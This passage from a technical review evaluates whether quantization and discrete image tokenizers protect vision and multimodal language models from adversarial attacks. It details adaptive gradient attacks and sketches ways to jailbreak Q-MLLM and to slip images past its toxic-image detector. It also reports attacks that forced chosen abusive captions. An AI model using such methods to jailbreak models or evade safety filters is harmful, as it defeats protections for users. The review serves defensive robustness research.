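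Athalye and colleagues note that quilting might resist attacks better if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked. This would protect a company only while it kept the patch collection and procedure secret. With text-space projection, the codebook is already public if the model's weights are.

### Codebooks fitted to the data

Chen and colleagues also used BPDA to attack the codebooks they had built from training images, on CIFAR-10 and on four other collections. In the table below, a clustering method chose 2 shades for each of the two grayscale collections and 300 colors for the others. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. All results are accuracy under attack, in percent, for networks that Chen and colleagues did not retrain on quantized images:

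| Images | Ordinary network | With codebook | Adversarially trained network | With codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 75.4 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 48.4 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| GTSRB | 7.8 | 14.6 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet | 27.5 | 33.8 | 5.2 | 12.2 |

The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for GTSRB. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ordinary networks were attacked with smaller budgets (2/255 and 1/255) than the adversarially trained ones (8/255 and 4/255), so the results for the two kinds of network can't be compared on those datasets.

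The MNIST result is the best evidence that quantization can help against an attacker who knows about it. Even an adversarially trained network gained 4.5 points. Fashion-MNIST images have the same size and format but are harder to protect because they contain many shades of gray. On that dataset, choosing codes by the frequency of each shade gave the ordinary network 38.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.4% with a different codebook. It also reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack to 66.5%, below its accuracy without rounding.

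The codebooks helped much less on color images. The largest gain was 7 percentage points, for the adversarially trained ImageNet network, but the attack still fooled it on almost 88% of images. The ordinary ImageNet network faced only a one-step attack, so its 33.8% accuracy may overstate its robustness.

Adversarial training on quantized images did not solve the problem. With a codebook of 50 colors on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images but no more than 50% on new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network learns the right labels for the combinations of codes near its training images, but that new images have different combinations nearby.

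A defense can also choose a new codebook for each image. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) argues that this can provably beat any fixed codebook on some collections of images. For example, if a digit is drawn in two light shades, such as 150 and 250 on the 0–255 scale, a fixed black-and-white codebook would turn both shades white and erase the digit, while a codebook taken from the image would keep them apart. The argument applies when an image has a few well-separated shades, which photographs usually lack. Zhang and Liang's randomized defense also chose its colors from the image but did badly without its random noise, which suggests that adapting the codebook to each photograph adds little protection by itself.

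### Quantization inside the network

Engineers often quantize a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and activations (the values it computes for each input) to save memory and computing time. Quantizing the weights alone doesn't limit the inputs an attacker can use, and the output can still change smoothly with the pixels. Quantizing the activations puts rounding steps between the pixels and the output, so it is closer to what an image tokenizer does.

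Rounding activations can increase an attack's effect once earlier layers have amplified the perturbation. In Lin, Gan and Han's experiments, rounding activations to 5 bits lowered the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks under a one-step attack by a further 25 and 9 percentage points, but hardly changed their accuracy on clean images.

Their Defensive Quantization method is the penalty on amplification mentioned earlier. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, the network minimizes

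$$L + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \lVert W_l^\top W_l - I \rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A matrix for which $W_l^\top W_l = I$ preserves the length of every vector, so a small perturbation may stay too small to push many activations across a boundary.

At the strongest penalty Lin and colleagues tried, quantizing to between 1 and 5 bits raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 0.7 to 2.7 points, so quantization no longer hurt and may have helped slightly. Their attack used straight-through gradients, so it did not stall simply because the rounding had no gradient. But such a small gain under a one-step attack is weak evidence of how the method would do against a stronger attacker.

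They also reimplemented an earlier defense that quantized activations with a different function. They found severe gradient masking during its adversarial training, and it was no more accurate under black-box attack than a network without quantization.

### Discrete tokens alongside pixels

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) reports that adding learned discrete codes to a vision transformer's input improved accuracy on seven ImageNet benchmarks whose images differ from the training photographs. This is a different kind of robustness from resistance to adaptive attackers. Vision transformers, such as CLIP's encoder, process an image as a sequence of patches. The paper's method combines two descriptions of each patch, one computed from the pixels and one based on a discrete token.

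Those benchmarks measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar images, not against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses. A discrete token may help because it keeps the general appearance of a patch and discards details that vary between image collections. But an attacker can look for the details that change the token.

The design also leaves a continuous path from the pixels to the output, so an attacker could follow gradients along that path even if the discrete tokens blocked all gradients through them. The reported gains are therefore evidence that learned codes can carry useful visual information, but they don't support the claim that discretizing inputs stops gradient attacks.

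### Compression that redraws the image

A defender can run every image through a learned codec before classifying it, hoping the reconstruction will leave out the attacker's perturbation. A learned codec uses one neural network to compress an image into a short string of bits and another to reconstruct it. Some codecs reconstruct a blurry average of the images that fit the stored bits. Others fill in plausible detail, so the result looks like a real photograph even where its texture differs from the original.

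In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several compression defenses with strong white-box and adaptive methods. They broke codecs that produced unrealistic reconstructions, but codecs that produced realistic, high-fidelity ones were substantially more resistant. They report that gradient masking does not explain the difference, and suggest that realistic reconstructions are inherently more robust because they stay close to the distribution of natural images.

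The realistic codecs' robustness must come from how they reconstruct the image. Quantization can't explain it, because every codec, including the ones that Räber and colleagues broke, reduces an image to a finite string of bits.

Realism could plausibly provide real protection. If the codec stores only an image's broad content and generates the fine texture, it will discard a perturbation hidden in the texture. The classifier then receives texture like that of its training images, which it should handle well. To succeed, the attacker would have to alter the stored content, which might require larger changes to the pixels.

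But the evidence consists of attacks that failed, possibly because the search is hard. Even useful gradients can lead an attacker to one of many poor solutions, especially if the reconstruction is random or involves a long chain of steps. Räber and colleagues themselves describe realism as an obstacle that future attacks need to overcome.

Earlier defenses that tried to make images look natural are a reason for caution. PixelDefend uses a generative model that has learned which images are likely to replace each input with a more likely image close to it. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and thought attacking the whole system would be impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9% by using a substitute gradient.

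Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with an image from a generator network, had a more ambiguous result. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce images of handwritten digits that looked almost the same as the originals but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the defense would return these images unchanged and so fail completely. The real version altered them because its reconstruction was imperfect, and the best practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Most of the remaining robustness thus came from flaws in the reconstruction, which made the attack harder to carry out.

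A similar test could help settle the question for realistic codecs. An attacker could search directly among the images the codec can reconstruct for ones that are close to the original and fool the classifier. If such images are common, realism alone doesn't make the classifier robust, and the protection depends on how hard it is to steer the codec towards them. If a thorough search finds few, Räber and colleagues' explanation becomes much more convincing.

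### How the defenses compare

In the table below, "broken" means that adaptive attacks removed most or all of the apparent protection, and "weakened" means that they removed some but left a substantial part. "Surviving" means that the defense still showed a benefit in the strongest adaptive test described here, which may not be very strong. "RA" is robust accuracy.

| Defense | Original or static result | Strongest adaptive result | Status |
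|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% RA | About 8% RA | Broken |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Detected 84.5% of successful attacks | He and colleagues evaded a two-squeezer version on every image | Broken |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | Detected 98.2% of successful attacks | 68% attack success against the strict detector, with large changes | Weakened |
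| 4-bit rounding, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% accuracy over eleven attacks | 6.7% RA at 2/255 | Broken |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | Already weak in the original tests | Bypassed by Athalye and colleagues | Broken |
| Quilting and total variance minimization, ImageNet | Over 60% accuracy for the strongest defenses | 0% for the strongest defense | Broken |
| Two-shade codebook, MNIST | 0% RA without it | 75.4% RA at 0.3 | Surviving |
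| Codebook of 300 colors, CIFAR-10 | 4.2% RA without it | 8.6% RA at 2/255 | Broken |
| Defensive Quantization, CIFAR-10 | 49.1% RA with the penalty alone | Up to 51.8% RA, under a one-step attack | Surviving, small gain |
| Discrete tokens in vision transformers | Better on seven benchmarks of unfamiliar images | None among those benchmarks | Not adaptively tested there |
| Codecs with unrealistic reconstructions | – | Broken by Räber and colleagues | Broken |
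| Codecs with realistic reconstructions | – | Substantially more resistant | Surviving, cause unclear |

Rounding single color values, rounding the strengths of wave patterns and choosing whole patches all failed on photographs, so the thermometer code's design can't explain all the failures. Each exception seems to depend on more than discreteness. The two-shade codebook works because MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, Defensive Quantization relies mostly on less sensitive layers, and the realistic codecs differ from the broken ones in their reconstructions.

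Quilting is probably the most informative precedent for an image tokenizer because it also chooses codes for whole patches. But quilting compares patches by their pixels, while a tokenizer compares the outputs of a learned encoder. That encoder could make codes harder or easier to change.

### Automated re-evaluation

Researchers have done most adaptive evaluation by hand, which is one reason many defenses never get a thorough test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether language models can do this work on their own. An AI agent has to attack published defenses against adversarial examples using the researchers' real code. The benchmark also includes an easier set of defenses that resemble homework exercises.

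In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues' agent broke 75% of the exercise-style defenses but only 13% of the real ones. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. The researchers attribute the gap to real code being harder to attack. The low scores therefore measure the agents' skill at the time and are not evidence that the unbroken defenses are robust.

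Those scores are also too old to show what agents can do in late 2026. As agents improve, defenders will be less able to count on a shortage of skilled attackers. Anyone proposing a new quantization defense could also use such agents to look for a substitute gradient or a better search before publishing a robustness figure.

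## A multimodal defense tested by its authors: Q-MLLM

Q-MLLM is the strongest published case for discretizing the image inputs of a multimodal language model. Zhao and colleagues presented it in February 2026 at NDSS, a security conference. It adds two quantizers after the projector of a LLaVA-style model. In its developers' tests, a gradient attack that often jailbreaks ordinary models never succeeded against it, even when allowed to change the image by any amount.

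### Design and training

Q-MLLM passes CLIP's 576 patch embeddings and its usually discarded global embedding through a linear projector. It then replaces each patch embedding with the nearest of 16,000 codes, which the language model receives along with the user's text. Because the codebook is learned rather than taken from the vocabulary, Q-MLLM is a test of whether discreteness itself protects a model, independent of projection into text space.

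The global embedding has a separate codebook of only 128 codes, used to detect toxic images. To label the codes, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 example images from each toxic category and 500 neutral images through the model and recorded which code each one received. If more than 60% of the images at a code come from one toxic category, the code takes that label. For example, a code with 14 gun pictures and 6 neutral ones would be labeled "gun", because 70% of its images show guns. With 11 gun pictures and 9 neutral ones, guns would make up only 55%, so the code would count as neutral. When a new image is assigned a toxic code, Q-MLLM refuses before any input reaches the language model.

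Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and the language model stay fixed while the projector and the codebooks learn from about 558,000 captioned images. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{patch}} + L_{\text{global}}) + 0.1\,L_{\text{sem}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ measures how badly the language model predicts the caption from the codes, and $L_{\text{sem}}$ is the squared distance between the quantized global embedding and the language model's own representation of the caption. The other two terms belong to the two quantizers. For an embedding $x$ and its code $Q(x)$, each has the form

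$$\lVert Q(x) - \mathrm{sg}[x] \rVert^2 + 0.25\, \lVert x - \mathrm{sg}[Q(x)] \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ again tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant. The first part pulls the code towards the embedding, and the second pulls the embedding towards the code.

In the second stage, the projector and codebooks stay fixed while the language model learns to use the codes by training on 665,000 conversations about images.

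Neither stage makes the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes. Zhao and colleagues cite Defensive Quantization as an inspiration, but nearly all of that method's benefit came from a penalty on amplification, and Q-MLLM has no such penalty.

### Results and costs

The main measure is the defense success rate, the share of tests in which GPT-4o classifies the model's reply as not harmful. Two of the four attacks use gradients. ImgJP perturbs an image so that the model starts its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 520 requests, and they tested VAA, Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack, with 40. The other two attacks make the harmful content visible in the image. FigStep writes it as text, and MM-SafetyBench uses pictures that an image generator made from harmful prompts.

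The table gives defense success rates in percent. It includes ETA, the defense that checks and rewrites replies, because ETA leaves the visual tokens continuous.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | ETA | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, budget 8/255 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 96.1 | 100 |
| ImgJP, budget 16/255 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 100 |
| ImgJP, unlimited | 26.2 | 57.3 | 94.6 | 100 |
| VAA, unlimited | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
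| FigStep | 43.0 | 67.8 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 96.5 |

Q-MLLM averages 98.4% over the six rows. An 8-billion-parameter version and one built on a different model, InstructBLIP, also reached 100% against ImgJP at every budget. They did somewhat worse on FigStep (92.4% and 90.2%) and MM-SafetyBench (90.4% and 87.8%).

Zhao and colleagues asked the models to describe about 16,000 toxic images, including weapons, gore, alcohol and pornography. Q-MLLM's defense success rate averaged 75.9%, compared with 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 66.8% for the best competing defense. Q-MLLM's rate ranged from 62.9% for insulting gestures to 92.3% for pornography. The detector wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images.

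Quantization adds only about 5% to the time needed to answer, but Q-MLLM does worse on visual tasks than LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, the average score fell from 83.3 to 78.9. On MM-Vet, which covers a wider range of visual tasks, it fell from 29.2 to 27.9, with the largest loss in recognition (33.1 to 27.2).

Fine-tuning on a richer dataset raised Q-MLLM's scores to 83.9 on POPE and 29.8 on MM-Vet, slightly above LLaVA-1.5's. But LLaVA-1.5 was not fine-tuned on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show that quantization leaves performance intact. There are also no attack results for the improved model, so it is unclear whether it is as hard to jailbreak as the original.

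### What the detector contributes

The result on toxic images seems to come entirely from the detector. It misclassified 19.0% of gun pictures as neutral, and Q-MLLM's defense success rate on guns was 81.0%. It missed 16.9% of knife pictures, and the success rate was 83.1%. The miss rate and the success rate add up to 100% in all seven categories, to within a tenth of a point. Either the reported success rates count only the detector's decisions, or the language model described practically every toxic image that got past the detector. Either way, the result shows no sign that quantizing the patches helped.

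The 75.9% also comes from a static test, because Zhao and colleagues did not perturb the toxic images. An attacker trying to fool the detector wouldn't need a substitute gradient, because the distance from the global embedding to each code changes smoothly with the pixels. The attacker could use ordinary gradients to find how to move the embedding away from the "gun" code and towards a neutral one. Most toxic categories fall mainly on one or two codes, so the attacker would have few codes to avoid.

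The detector's contribution to the jailbreak results is harder to determine because there was no test with it switched off. It rarely flags ordinary pictures, but it may flag heavily perturbed ones more often, and some MM-SafetyBench pictures show the kind of content it is designed to flag. Every refusal triggered by the detector would count as a success for the defense.

The language model is another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues list Llama-2-7B as the base of Q-MLLM-7B and Vicuna-7B as the base of LLaVA-1.5, and language models can differ a lot in how readily they refuse. Q-MLLM also scored 5 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on science questions, which quantization is unlikely to explain. The cleanest comparison would be with a model that has the same language model and training data as Q-MLLM but uses continuous visual tokens, and there are no results for such a model.

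Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantization blurs the harmful content in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Lost image content could raise scores on these benchmarks without any real refusals, as in ETA's mapping experiment. But Q-MLLM's score for reading text on MM-Vet fell only from 21.2 to 19.4, so illegible images probably explain little of the rise from 43.0% to 96.6% on FigStep.

A control without images is more favorable to Q-MLLM. With text-only requests, its defense success rate was 100% on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and 97.5% on VAA. Adding the images therefore lowered the rate by less than 4 points on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and did not lower it on VAA. The single VAA failure was a request for a tweet with a racist argument, which the model wrote with or without an image. Zhao and colleagues then edited the model to refuse that request, and its rate on VAA rose to 100%.

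These results show that images of the kinds tested barely weaken Q-MLLM's refusals. They don't show whether an attacker could find better ones.

### Why the attack stalled

Zhao and colleagues attribute the robustness against gradient attacks to a blocked gradient path. They argue that the lookup has no useful derivative and that a stop-gradient operation keeps the attacker from computing gradients from the output back to the pixels.

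But a stop-gradient is an instruction to the software that computes gradients. A white-box attacker runs that software on their own copy of the model and can change the instruction without affecting the forward calculation, which determines how the deployed model behaves.

Like other models with learned codebooks, Q-MLLM needed a substitute gradient for training. The gradient of the caption loss could reach the projector only through the quantizer, and Zhao and colleagues say they used an approximation to pass it through. An attacker can use the same approximation and then backpropagate through the CLIP encoder, which is differentiable.

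An attacker could also work in two steps, first searching for a sequence of codes that jailbreaks the language model, much as existing programs search for text strings, and then altering the picture until its patches produce those codes. The second step can use true gradients because the distance between a patch embedding and a chosen code varies smoothly. It might still fail, since each embedding depends on the whole picture and some combinations of codes may be unreachable.

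To support their explanation, Zhao and colleagues track the attacker's loss over 2,000 steps of an unlimited ImgJP attack. The attack used a request to design an assassination weapon. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell steadily and was below 50 after 500 steps. On Q-MLLM, with the usual step size of 1/255, it fell for about 250 steps and then stopped falling. With a step size of 4/255, it swung more widely and took about 500 steps to settle. With much smaller step sizes, it barely changed and settled at a substantially higher value.

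The loss may have stopped falling because no better image exists or because the search got stuck. At least the runs with the smallest steps probably got stuck, since other runs found images with a lower loss against the same model, and no run had a limit on the perturbation.

Zhao and colleagues say that small steps never push an embedding out of its cell, but small steps should add up if they keep pointing the same way, as in the earlier example of a rounded pixel. Even at 0.5/255 per step, a pixel could cross its whole range in 510 steps, about a quarter of the 2,000-step run. If the embeddings did stay in their cells throughout, the attack probably had no gradient or one that kept changing direction.

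The loss fell early in the attack, so some gradient must have reached the pixels. With a gradient of exactly zero, the pixels would never have moved and the loss would have been flat from the start. The attack code may have inherited the gradient approximation used in training. If so, ImgJP was already a crude straight-through attack, and its failure is better evidence of robustness than it first appears. Zhao and colleagues do not say which gradient the attack used, and they report no attack deliberately built around a substitute gradient.

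### Must an unlimited attack succeed?

ImgJP had no successes against Q-MLLM at 8/255, at 16/255 or with no limit on how much it could change the image. Its failure even without a limit looks like one of the warning signs of gradient masking. In their 2019 guide to evaluating defenses, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to raise the perturbation budget until attacks succeed 100% of the time, and to check that success rises with the budget.

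That guide is for classifiers, where an unlimited attacker can always succeed by submitting a picture from another class, but a jailbreak has no guaranteed solution. If no picture can make the model help with an assassination, the correct success rate for an unlimited attack is zero.

Tests on undefended models support this reply. With no limit on the perturbation, ImgJP still failed 26% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 57% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026), the success rate of a jailbreak attack on an undefended model rose from 58% to 66% as the perturbation budget grew, then stayed at 66% with even larger budgets. If every sound attack should succeed 100% of the time, these results would imply that these continuous models are masking their gradients too. Alternatively, the attacks may have been weak in all these cases. Carlini, Nasr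 and colleagues succeeded every time against LLaVA in 2023, although they only needed it to produce a toxic phrase.

The nearest thing to a theorem on the other side comes from Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. They prove that for a standard language model architecture, nearly every setting of the weights allows almost any output, provided the attacker can choose the input vectors freely. The core of the proof concerns a layer of the form

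$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where $f$ is continuous and $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales its input to a bounded length. Because of the rescaling, the output of $f$ can never be longer than some number $M$. To find an input that gives a target $y$, consider the function $F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Its output is never longer than $M + \lVert y \rVert$, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point $x^*$ where it was. Then $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, which rearranges to $g(x^*) = y$.

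This result doesn't show that a jailbreaking image exists for Q-MLLM. The proof requires a free choice among all real vectors, but Q-MLLM's language model accepts only 16,000 of them in each image position. Jiang and Haghtalab note that, for the same reason, their theorems don't directly cover attacks through text prompts. The result doesn't quite cover LLaVA either, because an attacker there controls only the image positions and can reach only vectors the encoder can produce. It also doesn't provide a way to find the input. Quantization does remove one general argument that harmful inputs must exist, but that isn't evidence that none exist.

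Other theorems cover discrete inputs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with weight $1 - \alpha$. Each sentence in a prompt that the bad component would be likelier to write shifts the balance towards it. If a sentence multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$ on average, the odds after $n$ sentences are roughly

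$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}.$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta = 1$, about 14 sentences would make the two components equally likely. As long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the components are different enough, some prompt brings out the bad behavior. *Mission Impossible* (2024) also argues on statistical grounds that jailbreaks are inevitable.

Both results concern text. They show that a finite vocabulary doesn't by itself rule out jailbreaks, but they don't show that a sequence of image codes can jailbreak a model the way those sentences can. An attacker who can succeed with a text prompt alone also doesn't need an image.

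The number of possible inputs gives a rough sense of what Q-MLLM would have to withstand. Zhao and colleagues argue that having only 16,000 patch codes to work with makes the attacker's task much harder. But 576 patches with 16,000 options each allow

$$16{,}000^{576} \approx 10^{2421}$$

sequences. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has only about $10^{90}$ forms, and attackers have found jailbreaks among strings of that length. Many of the code sequences may be out of reach for any real picture, and sheer numbers can't prove that even one of them is harmful. They do make it risky to assume that there are none.

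Some images do get harmful replies from Q-MLLM. It refused all the FigStep requests as plain text but failed on 3.4% of them with the pictures, so the pictures caused the failures. An attacker with an unlimited budget could submit one of those pictures. This doesn't prove that ImgJP missed an image that would have worked, because ImgJP used different requests and stated them openly in the text.

### Tests that could settle the question

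Testing the attack on a harmless target would avoid the dispute about unlimited attacks. Suppose the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and tries to make Q-MLLM give the exact description it gives for a particular picture of a cat. A solution is known to exist, because the attacker could submit the cat picture. If the attack can't find a solution, its failure on harmful requests is weak evidence of robustness. If it reliably gets the cat description but never gets a harmful reply, the case for robustness becomes much stronger. In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues similarly tested text attacks on cases with known solutions.

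The direct test would be a BPDA attack with the detector included in the loss. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* shows that such tests are practical for multimodal models. Its defense drops some visual tokens. At the largest budget, a static attack that ignored the defense succeeded 14% of the time, while one that computed gradients through the whole dropping rule succeeded 32% of the time. The defense still helped, since the undefended model failed 66% of the time, but the static test understated the attack success rate by more than half.

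The evaluation also omits attacks that don't use gradients. In discussing limitations, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee robustness to Square Attack and two similar random search methods. They expect these methods to struggle with a large language model and a complicated goal, which is plausible but untested. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying random noise and adversarial images made against other models.

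Zhao and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run all of these tests. No independent re-evaluation appears to have come out by early December 2026, so Q-MLLM's robustness against adaptive attackers is neither proven nor refuted.

A later release replaces the original quantizer with UniTok, an existing image tokenizer with eight codebooks of 4,096 codes each. The model card from Zhao and colleagues lists the same 98.4% average against jailbreaks and a slightly higher 78.4% on toxic images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacks UniTok itself using straight-through gradients.

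## Attacks on discrete image tokenizers

Developers built UniTok and similar tokenizers to help models read and generate images, not to defend them. But these tokenizers put a learned quantizer between the pixels and the models that use its codes, so attacking them is the most direct test of whether quantization protects those models. Rishika Bhagwatkar and three colleagues published the first systematic attacks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* in February 2026.

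The attacks targeted two tokenizers, TiTok and UniTok. TiTok turns a 256×256-pixel image into 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text, reads those codes. UniTok uses eight codebooks, and UniTok-MLLM connects it to the language model Llama-2-7B, which answers questions about images.

### Attacking the tokenizer or the whole model

The cheaper attack needs only the tokenizer. Let $h_i(x)$ be the encoder's embedding for token $i$ before quantization. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that makes

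$$\lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \rVert_2$$

large across the tokens. If the embeddings move far enough, they cross quantization boundaries and the codes change. The attacker needs no labels and doesn't have to know which model will read the codes. They don't need a substitute gradient either, because every step up to the embedding is smooth.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also measured the distance after quantization. With straight-through gradients, this leaves the gradient the same but changes the loss, which the attack uses to decide which perturbation to keep. The attack got weaker. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the smaller version of FuseLIP kept 50.2% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 37.8% when the attack measured the distance on the embeddings before quantization.

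The other attack is end-to-end. It starts from the model's final answer and follows the gradient back to the pixels, copying it past the lookup. Average accuracy under this attack was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Task | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | Classifying images (three datasets) | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP | Classifying and retrieving images (four datasets) | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
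| UniTok-MLLM | Answering questions about images (three datasets) | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

UniTok had no measurable robustness as a classifier, even at a perturbation size of 2/255. UniTok-MLLM did slightly better on average, but on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, its score fell from 59.6% to 2.1%.

The tokenizer-only attack also reduced UniTok's ImageNet accuracy to zero at 2/255, but it was much weaker against UniTok-MLLM and FuseLIP. UniTok-MLLM still answered 39.2% of questions correctly, and FuseLIP kept 70.5% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 2.6% under the end-to-end attack. Testing FuseLIP only with the tokenizer-only attack, which takes less compute, would have made it look fairly robust.

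Bhagwatkar and colleagues also manipulated the captions that UniTok-MLLM produces. In one experiment, they moved a picture's embeddings towards those of another picture, and the model described the other picture. In a second, they used the end-to-end attack to make the model output sentences they had chosen, including abusive and fraudulent ones. Both attacks stayed within 4/255. The paper shows a few examples but gives no success rate.

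The first captioning experiment closely resembles the dog-and-cat test suggested earlier for Q-MLLM. A solution was known to exist and the search found it, so UniTok's quantizer does not block this kind of search. The later release of Q-MLLM uses UniTok, so an attacker could probably steer its codes in the same way. The attacker would still need to find codes that jailbreak Q-MLLM's language model, and the captioning experiments don't show that any exist.

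### A straight-through attack that failed

An earlier test gave the opposite result. *SeiT* (2023) describes an image classifier that learns from discrete tokens instead of pixels, mainly to save storage. Under an attack with straight-through gradients, its accuracy fell only from 73.98% to 73.95% at the largest budget, presumably 8/255. The accuracy of a comparable pixel-based classifier fell to 2.8%.

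The paper warns that this could be gradient masking that a simple straight-through attack can't detect. Its noise test also gives reason for doubt, because random Gaussian noise lowered the token classifier's accuracy to 60.8%, far below its accuracy under attack. The paper doesn't give the noise strength in that comparison, so the noise may have exceeded the attack's budget. If it didn't, random changes did more damage than a gradient search, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

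SeiT's tokenizer differs from those that Bhagwatkar and colleagues broke and could be more robust, but it seems more likely that the attack on SeiT stalled. A straight-through gradient is enough to break some tokenizers, but its failure to break another is weak evidence that the tokenizer is robust.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried to make the tokenizers more robust by adapting a method for continuous encoders. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP so that its output for an attacked image would stay close to the original encoder's output for the clean image. If $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ the original, the loss for an image $x$ is

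$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

This is a form of adversarial training that requires no labels. The encoder's output for clean images also stays close to the original, so the rest of the model can remain unchanged.

For the tokenizers, Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied the same idea to the embeddings before quantization. They trained only the encoder, for one pass through ImageNet, and left the codebook and the language model as they were. They repeated this with four training budgets. The table gives average accuracy under the end-to-end attacks, in percent:

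| Training budget | UniTok, no attack | UniTok, 2/255 | UniTok, 4/255 | UniTok-MLLM, no attack | UniTok-MLLM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 62.5 | 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 38.6 |

Fine-tuning raised UniTok's accuracy at 4/255 from zero to as much as 51.5% but lowered its clean accuracy by 11 points. Training at 8/255 gave nearly the same robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about half as much. The averages overstate the improvement on hard tasks because they include Imagenette, which has only ten classes. On the full ImageNet, the best version reached 25.6% at 4/255, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 50.4%.

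Training only the encoder also takes less compute than training the whole system, and it generalizes better. In a test on TiTok, fine-tuning the encoder, codebook and classifier together on Imagenette gave 79.4% robust accuracy on that dataset, compared with 64.4% for encoder-only training. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the jointly trained tokenizer back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two retrieval tasks was only 31.8% and 15.2%, compared with 58.0% and 60.4% with the encoder-only method.

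Testing with only the tokenizer-only attack would have greatly overstated these gains. At 4/255, the UniTok version trained at that budget kept 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet under the tokenizer-only attack but only 10.5% under the end-to-end attack. For most of the fine-tuned versions of TiTok, the tokenizer-only attack didn't change a single code on average, yet the end-to-end attack still lowered FuseLIP's accuracy with those tokenizers. FuseLIP receives only the codes, so the end-to-end attack must have made code changes within the budget that the tokenizer-only attack missed.

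The fine-tuned tokenizers might also do worse against a better substitute gradient. But their improvement persisted when the attacker optimized against the whole model, and the quantizer can't have caused that improvement, because the original tokenizers already had a quantizer.

### Changing codes without causing harm

The number of codes an attack changes is a poor indicator of whether the attack works, even though quantization is supposed to protect a model by keeping its codes the same under small perturbations. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the tokenizer-only attack on FuseLIP at 4/255, successful attacks changed an average of 127 of the 128 codes, and unsuccessful attacks changed an average of 126.

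Counting changed codes ignores how far apart the old and new codes are. Suppose embeddings have only one coordinate and the codes are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. An embedding at 4.4 gets code 4. An attacker who pushes it to 4.6 changes the code to 5, and one who pushes it to 9.6 changes the code to 10. Both attacks change one code, but the first changes the quantized value by 1 and the second by 6, so the second is much more likely to affect the output of the model behind the quantizer.

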